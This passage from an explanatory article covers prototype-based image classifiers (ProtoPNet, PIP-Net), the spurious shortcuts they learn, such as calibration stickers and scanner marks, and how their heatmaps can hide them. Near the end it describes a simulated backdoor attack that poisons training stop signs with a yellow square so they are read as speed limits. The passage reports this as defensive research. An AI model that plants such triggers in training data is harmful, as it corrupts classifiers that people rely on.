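# Spurious shortcuts in prototype-based image classifiers

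## How prototype models classify images, and what a shortcut is

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that labels a picture by comparing pieces of it with pieces of its training pictures, and shows those training pieces to the user as the reason for its answer. That reason can be a bad one. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on photographs of skin lesions. Half of the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, included a coloured sticker (a colour calibration chart). The model learned prototypes of the sticker and used them as evidence that a lesion was benign.

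Researchers turned to prototypes because they were dissatisfied with the usual way of explaining a neural network, which is to train it first and then run a separate procedure to infer how it reached its outputs. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a persistent concern that these after-the-fact explanations may not match what the network actually computed. A prototype model is supposed to avoid this problem because the comparison it displays is a step in the calculation. If so, a person who looks through the prototypes should be able to spot a cue like the sticker. Whether that works, and whether spotting the cue is enough to get rid of it, depends on the details of the calculation.

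Most later work builds on ProtoPNet, the "prototypical part network" that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2024) contrasts it with an earlier design whose prototypes represented whole images. That design needed a second network, a decoder, to turn each prototype into a picture, and the pictures could be unrecognisable. ProtoPNet's prototypes represent parts of images, and it illustrates them with pictures taken directly from the training set.

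### One image through ProtoPNet

For example, the model might have to assign a photograph of a bird, 224 pixels on each side, to one of 200 species. A convolutional network (layers of small filters that slide across the picture) turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with a vector at each position. Each vector contains 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, and the space of these vectors is called the latent space. Each grid position corresponds to a region of the photograph. Simply dividing 224 by 7 gives a square 32 pixels on each side, but pixels well outside that square can also affect the vector.

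The model also stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. A prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid, and it stands for a patch of some training image. For each prototype, the model visits all 49 positions and computes the squared distance *d* between the prototype and the vector it finds there: subtract the two vectors entry by entry, square the differences, add them up. It then converts each distance into a similarity:

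$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite when *d* is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, while squared distances of 0.01, 1 and 10 score about 4.6, 0.7 and 0.1. The score rises steeply close to a perfect match but differs little between moderate and large distances.

Each prototype has its own 7 by 7 grid of similarities, and the model keeps only the largest value in each grid. A prototype therefore counts as present wherever in the image it matches, and a leaf in the corner can score as high as a wing in the middle. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31.

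For each species, the last layer multiplies every similarity by a weight and sums the results. A standard function, softmax, then turns the 200 sums into probabilities. When Chen and colleagues tested a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to one of the species' prototypes, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to another. With a weight of 1 on each, these two matches would add 10.891 to the total for "red-bellied woodpecker", and the user can see which training patch each part of the total came from.

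The review *This looks like what?* (2025) lists three reasons researchers call this design inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The first two are facts about the architecture and hold for any ProtoPNet, however badly it was trained. The third depends on training and is not guaranteed. "Meaningful" is also a weak condition, because a prototype that shows a recognisable sticker would meet it.

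### Training, projection and the heatmap

Training has three stages, and the modeller can cycle through them more than once.

Joint training adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together while the last layer stays frozen. In that layer, each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other, so resembling a sparrow prototype counts for "sparrow" and against every other species. Extra terms in the training objective pull the patches of an image towards prototypes of its own class and push them away from the rest. The objective uses one label per image and no annotations of parts such as the head or wing. Chen and colleagues cropped most of their bird photographs to the bounding boxes that came with the dataset, but the network can still find its distinguishing patches anywhere in the crop, including any background left inside it.

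After joint training, a prototype is a point in latent space with no corresponding image. Projection links each prototype to a real training patch by searching the training images of the same class for the patch whose vector is nearest, then replacing the prototype with that vector. This could in principle harm the classifier, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct and confident prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a short distance. Their guarantee is loose, however. With ten prototypes per class, the bound allows the correct class's score to fall by 7 or 8 points and a rival's to rise by as much, so the theorem covers only images on which the top two classes are at least about 14 points apart.

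Last-layer fitting then freezes the rest of the model and tunes only the last layer's weights, with a penalty that pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero. This is meant to make the model rely less on reasoning such as "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

The user sees a heatmap made from the same grid of similarities that the model used for scoring. The software takes the 7 by 7 grid from before the maximum is taken, enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels by smoothing between the values, and lays it over the photograph as colour. Chen and colleagues then draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the pixels with the top 5 per cent of heatmap values. The rectangle on the prototype's source image gives the picture that represents the prototype, and a similar one on the test image marks the part that supposedly matches. The overlay looks detailed but is built from only 49 numbers.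 It also relies on the assumption that a position in the grid depends on the corresponding spot in the photograph, which is often unreliable for reasons given in the next section.

### PIP-Net

The model in the sticker case was PIP-Net, a later design that Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues built to fix a fault in ProtoPNet and its relatives. *PIP-Net* illustrates the fault with clip-art pictures of two children, who are happy if the scene contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. The sun and the dog should each have their own prototype, but a ProtoPNet learns to give images of the same class the same prototypes, so it may put suns and dogs close together in latent space and cover both with one prototype. A user who sees that prototype illustrated by a sun would not know that dogs also activate it.

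PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without class labels. Training makes two altered copies of an image, with changes small enough that a person would still consider the copies alike, and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches in both to the same prototype. A second loss term pushes the network to use all its prototypes instead of assigning every patch to the same one. This is self-supervised learning, because the training signal comes from the images. The next phase uses class labels to fit the last layer and fine-tune the prototypes.

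PIP-Net also scores images differently. It has one output channel per prototype instead of measuring distance to a separately stored vector. At each grid position, the channels have non-negative values that sum to 1, which pushes every patch towards belonging to a single prototype. A prototype's presence score is the maximum value of its channel over all positions, so it lies between 0 and 1. A class's score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a non-negative weight for that class. Nauta and colleagues call this a scoring sheet. For example, if an image has presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for two prototypes, and a class gives them weights of 3 and 5 and ignores the rest, the class's score is 0.9 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.7.

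On the standard benchmark of 200 bird species, over 99 per cent of the weights linking prototypes to classes are zero, and the model uses about 495 prototypes where ProtoPNet has 2,000. A single prediction involves around ten prototypes, about four of them for the winning class. If the image contains none of the relevant prototypes, every class scores near zero and the model abstains. ProtoPNet cannot abstain this way because its softmax probabilities always add up to 1.

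None of this prevents the model from learning a sticker as a prototype. Self-supervision makes a prototype easier to interpret by encouraging its patches to look alike, but stickers look alike too. Nauta and colleagues mention "tree leaves" and "human skin" among the prototypes that do not match any object part. Because the weights are non-negative, nothing in an image can lower the benign score once a sticker has raised it, so the evidence for malignancy has to outweigh the sticker.

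### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test images drawn from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ from them systematically. The two definitions are consistent, because a cue with no real tie to the label tends to stop predicting it when the circumstances that produced the correlation change.

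Their toy example is worth having in mind. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, because the moons are smaller. The network went by location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout and fell to guessing when the shapes moved. A person would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training data favours shape over location, and so the network had no way to infer which rule its makers had in mind. (A convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut, the same paper notes. Plenty of others remain open to it.)

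The usual way of testing a classifier doesn't reveal that it relies on a shortcut. The developer randomly splits one collection of images into a training part and a test part. Both parts contain the shortcut, so the measured accuracy is high. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the correlation persists even in the images that developers use to choose between models. Testing the classifier on images without the suspected shortcut exposes the failure. Delzer and Bender also rightly complain that separate research communities study this failure under different names, such as "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans", which refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums.

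Shortcuts in photographs and scans come from three places, and it matters which, because they differ in how well a prototype can display them.

The most familiar shortcut is the background. Cows stand on grass in most photographs, so grass predicts "cow", and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognize a cow at the beach or report grazing sheep on an empty hillside. Background cues reflect real regularities in the world, so they are hard to remove by collecting different images. Chen and colleagues observed that when a ProtoPNet prototype's nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, the prototype is usually a background patch, and their software can prune such prototypes automatically. But a background that works as a shortcut goes with a single class, so its nearest patches would mostly come from that class and the pruning rule would tend to miss it.

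Artifacts of acquisition are traces of how someone took or handled the image. One pneumonia detector did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues explain that it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals. Delzer and Bender add a horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and cancer detectors that relied on how particular laboratories stained their samples. A tag is easy to see in a patch, but a stain or compression pattern spreads over the whole image, so a prototype that responds to it will show a patch of ordinary tissue with nothing obviously wrong.

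Other shortcuts are objects or marks that someone added to the scene, like the stickers beside the skin lesions. Researchers also add marks on purpose. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a blue square on every training picture of one bird species. Added marks are the easiest shortcuts to study because an experimenter can paste the mark into an image or leave it out and see how the score changes. The categories overlap (a ruler on a medical photograph could go under either of the last two), but this matters little.

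Bontempelli and colleagues argue that a confound can influence a ProtoPNet's output only if some prototype responds to it. This must be true because the last layer receives information only through the prototypes. However, the confound may not be visible in the picture of that prototype.

### Three questions to ask of a prototype

When a user looks at a prototype and the box that marks its match in a new image, it is easy to run several judgements together. They are worth pulling apart:

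1. Does the patch look like the class?
2. Does the score depend on what the patch shows?
3. Is that content part of what the label means?

An explanation is plausible if the patch looks like the class, which anyone who knows the class, or has seen enough pictures of it, can judge by eye. It is faithful if the score depends on what the patch shows. Looking at the patch cannot establish this, so someone has to change its content, run the model again and see whether the score changes. The question about the label's meaning concerns birds, skin or bones, so no experiment on the model can answer it.

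In the sticker example, the prototype shows a coloured calibration sticker, and the box on the test image marks another one. These stickers are typical of the benign pictures in the archive, so the patch looks like the class to someone who knows "benign" only from that archive. The score also depends on the stickers. When Nauta and colleagues pasted them into pictures of malignant lesions, the model began classifying the lesions as benign. The explanation describes the model's behaviour accurately, and its only fault is that a sticker is not part of what "benign" means. A user has to know something about dermatology, or at least about the stickers, to object. Grass behind a cow is harder to catch because the patch looks right and people are used to seeing cows on grass.

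A misplaced heatmap is a different kind of failure. Suppose a box is drawn around a bird's head, but the similarity comes from the branch beside it. The patch looks like the class, and a bird's head is part of what the species name means, so a user who skipped the middle question would accept this prototype. Yet covering the head would hardly change the score. The sun-and-dog prototype has a related defect because its score responds to the sun but also to something the picture never shows. In both cases the user is judging the wrong content, so it is too early to ask whether that content is legitimate.

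Sometimes even an expert cannot clearly answer the question about meaning. Nauta and colleagues also trained PIP-Net to detect hip fractures, and one of the two prototypes with the most weight for "fracture" repeatedly matched the joint between the thigh bone and pelvis, although the break was often slightly lower. They suggest that the white lines in those patches may be signs of arthritis and bone degeneration, which are more common in older people, whose bones also break more easily. The prototype would then be reasonably good at indicating who is likely to have a fracture, but not whether a particular bone is broken. The label "fracture" on the training images does not settle which of these the model was supposed to learn.

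## Why training can select a wrong cue and the explanation can hide it

A ProtoPNet's training labels do not identify which part of an image justifies them, so training selects whatever patches separate the classes in the training set. Some of these patches may be unrelated to what the labels mean, but the training objective does not distinguish them from relevant ones.

### What the three losses reward

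During joint training, Chen and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of three quantities, called losses. Let $x_i$ be one of *n* training images, $y_i$ its label, $Z_i$ the set of vectors in its grid and $P_{y_i}$ the set of prototypes belonging to its class. The losses are:

$$\text{Cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(y_i \mid x_i)$$

$$\text{Clustering} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{p \in P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z \in Z_i}\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

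$$\text{Separation} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{p \notin P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z \in Z_i}\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

Cross-entropy falls as the model gives more probability to the correct labels. The last layer's weights start out positive for a prototype's own class and negative for the others, so a disease prototype lowers cross-entropy if it matches diseased images strongly and healthy ones weakly, whatever it depicts.

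The clustering loss finds the distance from each image's closest patch to the nearest prototype of the image's own class, and averages these distances over the images. One close patch per image is therefore enough to keep the loss low. A printed mark works well as that patch because it looks almost the same every time, while lesions differ in size, outline and colour.

The separation loss uses the same search over the prototypes of the other classes, but its minus sign rewards larger distances. It penalises features that several classes share, such as a patch of sky behind every species of bird, so it filters out some irrelevant patches. But Chen and colleagues describe its purpose as encouraging concepts characteristic of one class and not of the others, and a mark that appears only on diseased scans fits that description.

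An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose half of the diseased scans in a training set carry a scanner mark and none of the healthy ones do. If we count only the disease prototypes, the clustering loss is an average over diseased scans and the separation loss is an average over healthy ones. Suppose also that a lesion prototype lies at a squared distance of 0.3 from the nearest patch of every diseased scan and 1.0 from the nearest patch of every healthy one. If it is the only disease prototype, the clustering loss is 0.3 and the separation loss is −1.0.

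Adding a prototype for the mark, at a distance of 0.01 from scans with the mark and 2.0 from scans without it, cuts the clustering loss almost in half, to 0.155. This is because the marked half of the diseased scans now have a prototype only 0.01 away. The separation loss stays at −1.0 because the lesion prototype is still the nearest one to the healthy scans. If nine in ten diseased scans carried the mark, a mark prototype alone would give lower losses than the lesion prototype alone, with a clustering loss of 0.209 and a separation loss of −2.0.

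Training may not always find the mark, because the outcome also depends on where the prototypes start and how easily the network can represent each feature. With ten prototypes per class, the model can learn both the mark and the lesion. But an image contributes less to the cross-entropy gradient as the model becomes more confident in its correct class, so once the mark is enough to classify the marked scans confidently, those scans do little to improve the lesion prototype. Bontempelli and colleagues report that confounds do end up as prototypes in practice, including text on lung X-rays and patches of sky, sea or foliage.

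### Projection supplies a real patch

Projection replaces each prototype with its nearest training patch. If joint training has left a prototype among the vectors that represent scanner marks, the nearest patch will be a scanner mark. Projection ensures that the patch comes from a real image of the right class, but it doesn't check whether the patch shows the lesion or whether a doctor would accept it as evidence.

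Chen and colleagues' theorem about predictions that survive projection doesn't help either. It applies equally to a scan that the model classified correctly because of its mark, so the correct prediction can survive projection along with the model's reliance on the mark.

Projection does help someone looking for shortcuts, because a compact mark copied from a real scan is usually recognisable as a mark, whereas a decoder's blurred output might not be.

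### How a mark outweighs a lesion

The same invented distances can be put through ProtoPNet's similarity formula, with ε at 0.0001 and a last-layer weight of 1 on both disease prototypes. The lesion prototype scores 1.47 on diseased scans and 0.69 on healthy ones. The mark prototype scores 4.61 where the mark is present and 0.41 where it is absent. There are four kinds of scan (the totals come from the unrounded similarities):

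| Scan | Lesion prototype | Mark prototype | Score for disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, with mark | 1.47 | 4.61 | 6.07 |
| Diseased, without mark | 1.47 | 0.41 | 1.87 |
| Healthy, with mark | 0.69 | 4.61 | 5.30 |
| Healthy, without mark | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

For simplicity, suppose the model answers "diseased" when the score exceeds a fixed cutoff, which stands in for the score of the healthy class. The training set contains every kind of scan except healthy ones with a mark. A cutoff of 1.5 classifies all of these scans correctly, along with a test set drawn from the same collection. If a hospital that marks all its scans then adopts the model, every healthy patient's scan there will score 5.30, and the model will answer "diseased".

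If all the diseased training scans had carried the mark, a cutoff of 3 would have worked just as well in training. With that cutoff, the model would also miss diseased scans without the mark, which score only 1.87. No cutoff can separate all the diseased scans from all the healthy ones, because a healthy scan with the mark scores 3.43 higher than a diseased scan without it.

The mark changes the score by 4.20 and the lesion by only 0.77. The last layer could correct this by giving the lesion prototype more than 5.4 times the weight of the mark prototype. But Chen and colleagues fit that layer to the same training images, in which the mark never indicates the wrong class. Their penalty on large weights applies only to the links between a prototype and classes other than its own, so it doesn't limit the weight linking the mark to disease.

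Part of the imbalance comes from the logarithm, which gives very high scores to near-perfect matches and so favours features that look identical every time. Bontempelli and colleagues describe an alternative similarity, $e^{-\gamma d}$, that levels off close to a perfect match. With γ set to 1, the gap is smaller, but the healthy scan with the mark still wrongly scores higher (1.36) than the diseased scan without it (0.88).

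In this example the explanation works as intended. A user who opened the result for the healthy scan would see that 4.61 of its 5.30 points came from a prototype illustrated by a scanner mark. But the explanation works only if the picture accurately shows what the prototype responds to, and the picture can fail to do so in several ways.

### Evidence from outside the box

The box on a test image marks a small region, but the vector behind it can depend on much more of the image. The pixels that can affect one position in the network's grid are its receptive field, which grows with every layer. A 3 by 3 filter covers a square three pixels wide, and a second one on top of it widens the square to five. After the network halves its grid once, each further 3 by 3 filter adds four pixels to the width, and after four halvings, each adds 32.

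In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) calculated the average receptive field at the layer where the comparison happens. It covers 100 per cent of the image in most of the networks used in earlier work on prototypes. The lowest figure, for VGG19, is about 70 per cent. Yet the box encloses only the top 5 per cent of heatmap values. They question whether it is fair to present such a small region as the source of the match, and add that a non-expert may mistake the smooth overlay for a score on every pixel.

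Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, prove by counterexample that a position in the grid need not correspond to the same position in the photograph. They pass a picture of 3 by 3 pixels, with only the top-left pixel lit, through two layers. Each layer shifts values one step down and to the right, and the second also shrinks the grid to 2 by 2. The lit value ends up at the bottom right. Enlarging that grid to the size of the picture, as ProtoPNet's software does, highlights the bottom-right corner, although the signal came entirely from the top-left pixel.

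A large receptive field shows only which pixels *can* affect a match, and most of them may have little influence. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) therefore tested trained models in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They define spatial misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's similarities that altering the image outside its highlighted region can cause. It would be zero if the region contained everything the match depended on.

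For each test photograph of a bird, Sacha and colleagues took the prototype with the strongest match and drew a box around the top 10 per cent of its heatmap values. They then searched for changes to the pixels outside the box that would weaken the match. In an ordinary ProtoPNet, the match weakened by an average of 23.7 per cent, and an average of 13.5 more prototypes of wrong species overtook it. The model's accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent. On photographs of cars, the match weakened by 28.4 per cent.

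These figures come from a search for damaging changes, so they overstate how much an ordinary background affects a match, but they show that the score can depend heavily on parts of the image outside the box. The effect also varies with the design. When ProtoPNet used a different network, VGG16, its match on birds weakened by only 7.0 per cent, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG16's narrower receptive field. In TesNet, a variant with another similarity formula, the match weakened by 3.4 per cent. TesNet's accuracy still fell by 5.8 points, so predictions can change even when the strongest prototype's match is stable.

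This can hide the scanner mark's influence. The vector at the lesion's position may have the whole scan in its receptive field, including the corner with the mark. Training favours letting the mark affect that vector because this helps separate the classes. Projection might then pick the lesion patch of a marked scan, and the user would see a convincing picture of a lesion with a box drawn round another lesion. The displayed patch would not contain the mark, so cropping the patch would not remove the mark's influence.

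Sacha and colleagues also found a way to reduce misalignment. They passed each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a matched region masked, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. Together these measures cut the weakening from 23.7 to 1.7 per cent and left accuracy on unaltered photographs at 76.5 per cent, although the second pass lengthened training by about 40 per cent. A model trained this way is more likely to match what is inside the box, which can still be a scanner mark.

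### Close in latent space, different to the eye

Even with a perfectly placed box, the user has to assume that the two patches are similar in a way a person would recognise. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state this assumption as an equivalence: a ProtoPNet scores two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a human. They argue that the model's reasoning is interpretable only if this equivalence holds, and that it can fail in both directions.

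This happens because the losses shape the latent space so that distances help to classify the training images, without using human judgements of similarity. Two things that look different can be close together if both indicate the same class, as the sun and the dog were in the clip-art example, and two patches that look the same can be far apart if a faint difference between them predicts the label. Projection doesn't remove either problem, because it ties the prototype to one real patch but doesn't control what else is nearby.

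The first failure is easier to notice because the user sees the model match patches that look different. When the model separates patches that look alike, the user can't tell from the picture what changed the score. Hoffmann and colleagues produced this second failure with image compression, in an experiment that the next section describes. They suspect that noise from scanners and ultrasound machines, or differences in lighting or zoom, could have similar effects. Deliberate, barely visible alterations to an image can also make the model's similarity scores differ from how similar the patches look to a person.

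Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They think the danger is modest with birds, where a person can easily spot a silly match, and greater with medical images, where the user may be hoping to learn from the model what a disease looks like. They also report that adversarial training, in which the model trains on deliberately altered images, and added variation in the training data make ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

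It can be hard to tell from the display which problem has occurred. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues examine a prototype showing the neck of a rusty blackbird. In the test images closest to it, the strongest match was on the eyes, the beak or the neck. A prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and a whole vehicle. They attribute this to imprecise enlargement of the similarity grid. That may be right, but the same pictures would result if the prototypes represented something other than necks or skis, such as dark glossy plumage or a certain kind of edge.

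More precise heatmaps still left it unclear which feature a prototype detects. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues traced the similarity score back through the network's layers to the pixels. For a red-breasted merganser, this method highlighted beaks, while the prototype's own picture showed the back of the head.

### Colour, texture or shape

Even when the box is in the right place and the two patches look alike, the user doesn't know which of their shared properties produced the match. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, give the example of a prototype that shows a white pelican's head. The prototype might respond to the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape.

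Nauta and colleagues test which visual properties a prototype depends on by making five altered versions of an image, each with one property changed: hue, saturation, contrast, shape (by warping the image with a wave) or texture (by smoothing away fine detail). The importance of a property is the prototype's similarity to the original image minus its similarity to the altered one, measured at the same position. If turning a blue bird purple barely changes the similarity, hue was not important. To describe a prototype in general, the method averages these differences over the training images, giving more weight to those that match the prototype well. The five alterations are tuned so that each moves an image the same average distance in latent space, which makes the results comparable.

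Some prototypes depend on a different feature from the one their patch suggests. One prototype shows webbed feet, but its matches depend mainly on hue, and the closest images from other species show red feet. Another shows a red eye, but the red has little effect on its matches. It also matches black-eyed birds, and the matches share a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye. A green patch from a spotted catbird matches a bird of a different colour because of its dotted texture.

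Prototypes that look alike can also respond to different features. Of four similar-looking pelican prototypes, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. A prototype's general description may not fit a particular match. One prototype depended mostly on shape, but some test images scored highly because of hue, texture or contrast.

A relevant patch can also contain an irrelevant property that the model learns as a shortcut. If the clinic that sees most of the malignant lesions has a camera with a warm tint, a prototype might show a malignant lesion but respond to the tint, and a doctor would approve the picture. Nauta and colleagues' test could show that hue dominates, but colour is also a legitimate sign in dermatology, so the doctor would still need to find out which colour difference the model had learned.

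The test covers only the properties that someone thought to alter, and smoothing an image to remove texture can blur its shapes too. There is also no independent record of what a prototype represents to check the results against.

A simpler remedy is to show more examples. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) changes the architecture so that several training patches illustrate each prototype, and reports accuracy comparable to the original models'. If all the patches are the same shade of blue but differ in shape, the user can guess that the prototype responds to blue. This works as long as the patches vary in everything except the property that matters. If every image of a malignant lesion in the training set came from the same camera, all the patches would show both a lesion and the camera's tint, and adding more patches would not show which one the prototype responds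 to.

### Exact sums and smaller receptive fields

None of these objections applies to the last layer, where the prototypes' contributions add up exactly to the class score. Wolf and colleagues, who strongly criticize the heatmaps, agree that a linear layer like this faithfully shows how its inputs lead to the prediction. Their one reservation is that ProtoPNet applies a logarithm between measuring distances and summing, so the score is linear in the similarities but not in the distances. They suggest dropping the logarithm.

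A prototype-based classifier provides a short list of what went into its answer, and an ordinary neural network has no comparable list. In the scanner example, the list shows that one prototype supplied 87 per cent of a healthy patient's disease score, so an investigator can start there. The prototype's contribution of 4.61 is exact, but attributing it to the scanner mark also relies on the prototype's picture.

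Two other approaches can make the heatmap more trustworthy. Wolf and colleagues keep the trained model and replace its heatmap. For each pixel, they estimate a Shapley value, the pixel's average contribution to the match across all combinations of other pixels it could join. Carmichael and colleagues instead change the model. Their PixPNet takes its vectors from a shallower network or an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller, and its heatmap assigns each similarity to the exact block of pixels that could have affected it.

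To compare this heatmap with the usual enlarged grid, Carmichael and colleagues start from an image of random noise and restore the photograph's pixels in the order in which the heatmap ranks them. They record how much of the photograph has to return before the prototype's similarity is back at its original value. A good heatmap needs few pixels. These are some of their results on the 200 bird species:

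| Network | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, PixPNet heatmap | Pixels needed, enlarged grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, earlier layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG16, later layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG19, later layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

The new heatmap is better in every row, and much better in two. Shrinking the receptive field from 70 to 10 per cent of the image lowers accuracy by almost five points. The most accurate PixPNet, at 81.8 per cent, has an average receptive field of 100 per cent, so it lacks the design's main advantage. The original ProtoPNet reached 80.2 per cent, but on photographs cropped to the bird. Carmichael and colleagues also found that its published code lets accuracy on the test set influence training.

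With a small receptive field, a scanner mark can affect the score only through a prototype that matches at or near the mark, where a user has a chance of seeing it. A vector that depends on only a tenth of the scan, for example, cannot pick up a mark from the far corner. Training can still select the mark instead of the lesion, because the mark fits inside a small field. A small field also doesn't help users locate a stain, a tint or a compression pattern, which is present in every patch.

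## Experiments that plant a known mark in the training images

In an ordinary dataset, an investigator doesn't know how much the model depends on what a suspicious prototype shows, or whether finding no suspicious prototypes means there is no shortcut. Planting a mark solves both problems, because the experimenter knows where the mark is in every image and can test the model on two copies of the same picture that differ only in the mark. The gap in accuracy between the two sets of copies measures how much the model relies on the mark. The experimenter can then check whether the prototypes and heatmaps reveal that reliance. This is the strongest test of a prototype explanation because the right answer is known in advance.

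### A yellow square on stop signs

In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) ran such an experiment on traffic signs filmed from a moving car. They grouped the dataset's 47 kinds of sign into five classes (restriction, speed limit, stop, warning and yield) and pasted a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, onto the bottom of every stop sign in the training set. They trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class, using ResNet34, a standard 34-layer network, to produce the grid of vectors.

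The model classified 100 per cent of stop signs correctly when the test images had the square and 6.5 per cent when they did not. (The preprint's text gives 6.3, but its table and the later journal version both give 6.5.) Removing the square led the model to assign nearly all the stop signs to another class, a worse result than random guessing among five classes, which would get about 20 per cent right.

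The ten stop-sign prototypes should have made this obvious, but none of their heatmaps clearly marked the square. Prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to include part of it. Gautam and colleagues tested this by pruning the prototypes, one at a time and in combination, and measuring accuracy on marked stop signs each time. Accuracy fell only when they removed 6 or 8, and it fell furthest, to 21.6 per cent, when they removed both. At this point inspection seemed to have worked, because pruning had confirmed what the blurry heatmaps suggested.

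Gautam and colleagues then refitted the last layer to adjust the weights of the remaining prototypes, which recovered most of the lost accuracy on marked signs. The table gives these results and those of a second model, which they trained with the square on only half of the stop signs.

| Model | Stop signs with the square | Stop signs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Square on all training stop signs | 100% | 6.5% |
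| After pruning prototypes 6 and 8 | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| After refitting the last layer | 88.8% | 38.2% |
| Square on half of training stop signs | 100% | 94.6% |
| After pruning prototypes 4 and 9 | 100% | 93.0% |
| After refitting the last layer | 100% | 94.5% |

The refit didn't change the convolutional network or the remaining prototypes, so those prototypes must have already been responding to the square. After the two most suspect prototypes were removed, the contributions of the rest were presumably too small to identify the class until the refit increased them. If the refit used the original training images, as ProtoPNet's procedure does, nothing in the data penalized relying on the square, which was still on every stop sign. A refit on stop signs without the square would have tested whether the remaining prototypes also held enough information about the sign itself, but Gautam and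 colleagues don't report one.

The table shows that pruning raised accuracy on bare signs from 6.5 to 38.2 per cent, which is hard to explain. ProtoPNet's similarities are always positive, so removing prototypes that favour "stop" should lower a stop sign's score for that class, with or without a square. The last-layer weights might account for the rise, but Gautam and colleagues don't report them. They note that accuracy on bare signs stayed at 38.2 per cent after the refit and conclude that the refit had not made the model rely on anything more meaningful.

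The model trained with the square on half of its stop signs did much better, classifying 94.6 per cent of bare signs correctly at test. The other half of its training signs were bare, so it had to learn some feature of the sign itself. Judging by the heatmaps, prototypes 4 and 9 had learned the square, but pruning them changed almost nothing. Gautam and colleagues take this as further evidence that the heatmaps are misleading.

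That inference is weaker than the one from the first model. A model that recognises the lettering will correctly classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it even if pruning has removed every trace of the square from the model, so 100 per cent accuracy on marked stop signs can't show whether the square still affects its predictions. A better test would have been to paste the square onto yield signs and count how many the model classified as stop signs, much as Nauta and colleagues pasted stickers beside malignant lesions.

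### A square that makes the model wrong

Gautam and colleagues ran one version of the experiment in which the square conflicts with the sign. It imitates a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a chosen trigger produces a chosen wrong answer. They pasted the square onto 15 per cent of the training stop signs and labelled those images as speed limits. The resulting model correctly classified 96.0 per cent of stop signs without the square but only 1.0 per cent of those with it.

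This time the explanation did expose the problem. One of the ten speed-limit prototypes had visibly learned the square, while the other nine showed ordinary speed-limit signs. An inspector would have removed that prototype and approved the rest. When Gautam and colleagues removed it, accuracy on marked stop signs rose only from 1.0 to 6.5 per cent, and it fell to 2.5 per cent after they refitted the last layer. Accuracy on unmarked stop signs hardly changed (96.0 per cent after pruning, 95.6 after the refit).

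This result is more directly relevant to repair than the first. When the square was on every stop sign, the repair could have failed because the heatmaps were too vague to identify all the prototypes that relied on it. Here one prototype clearly showed the wrong cue, but after it was removed, the model still misclassified over 90 per cent of the marked signs. The backdoor still worked through the nine normal-looking prototypes or the network beneath them.

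### Tracing a match back to the pixels

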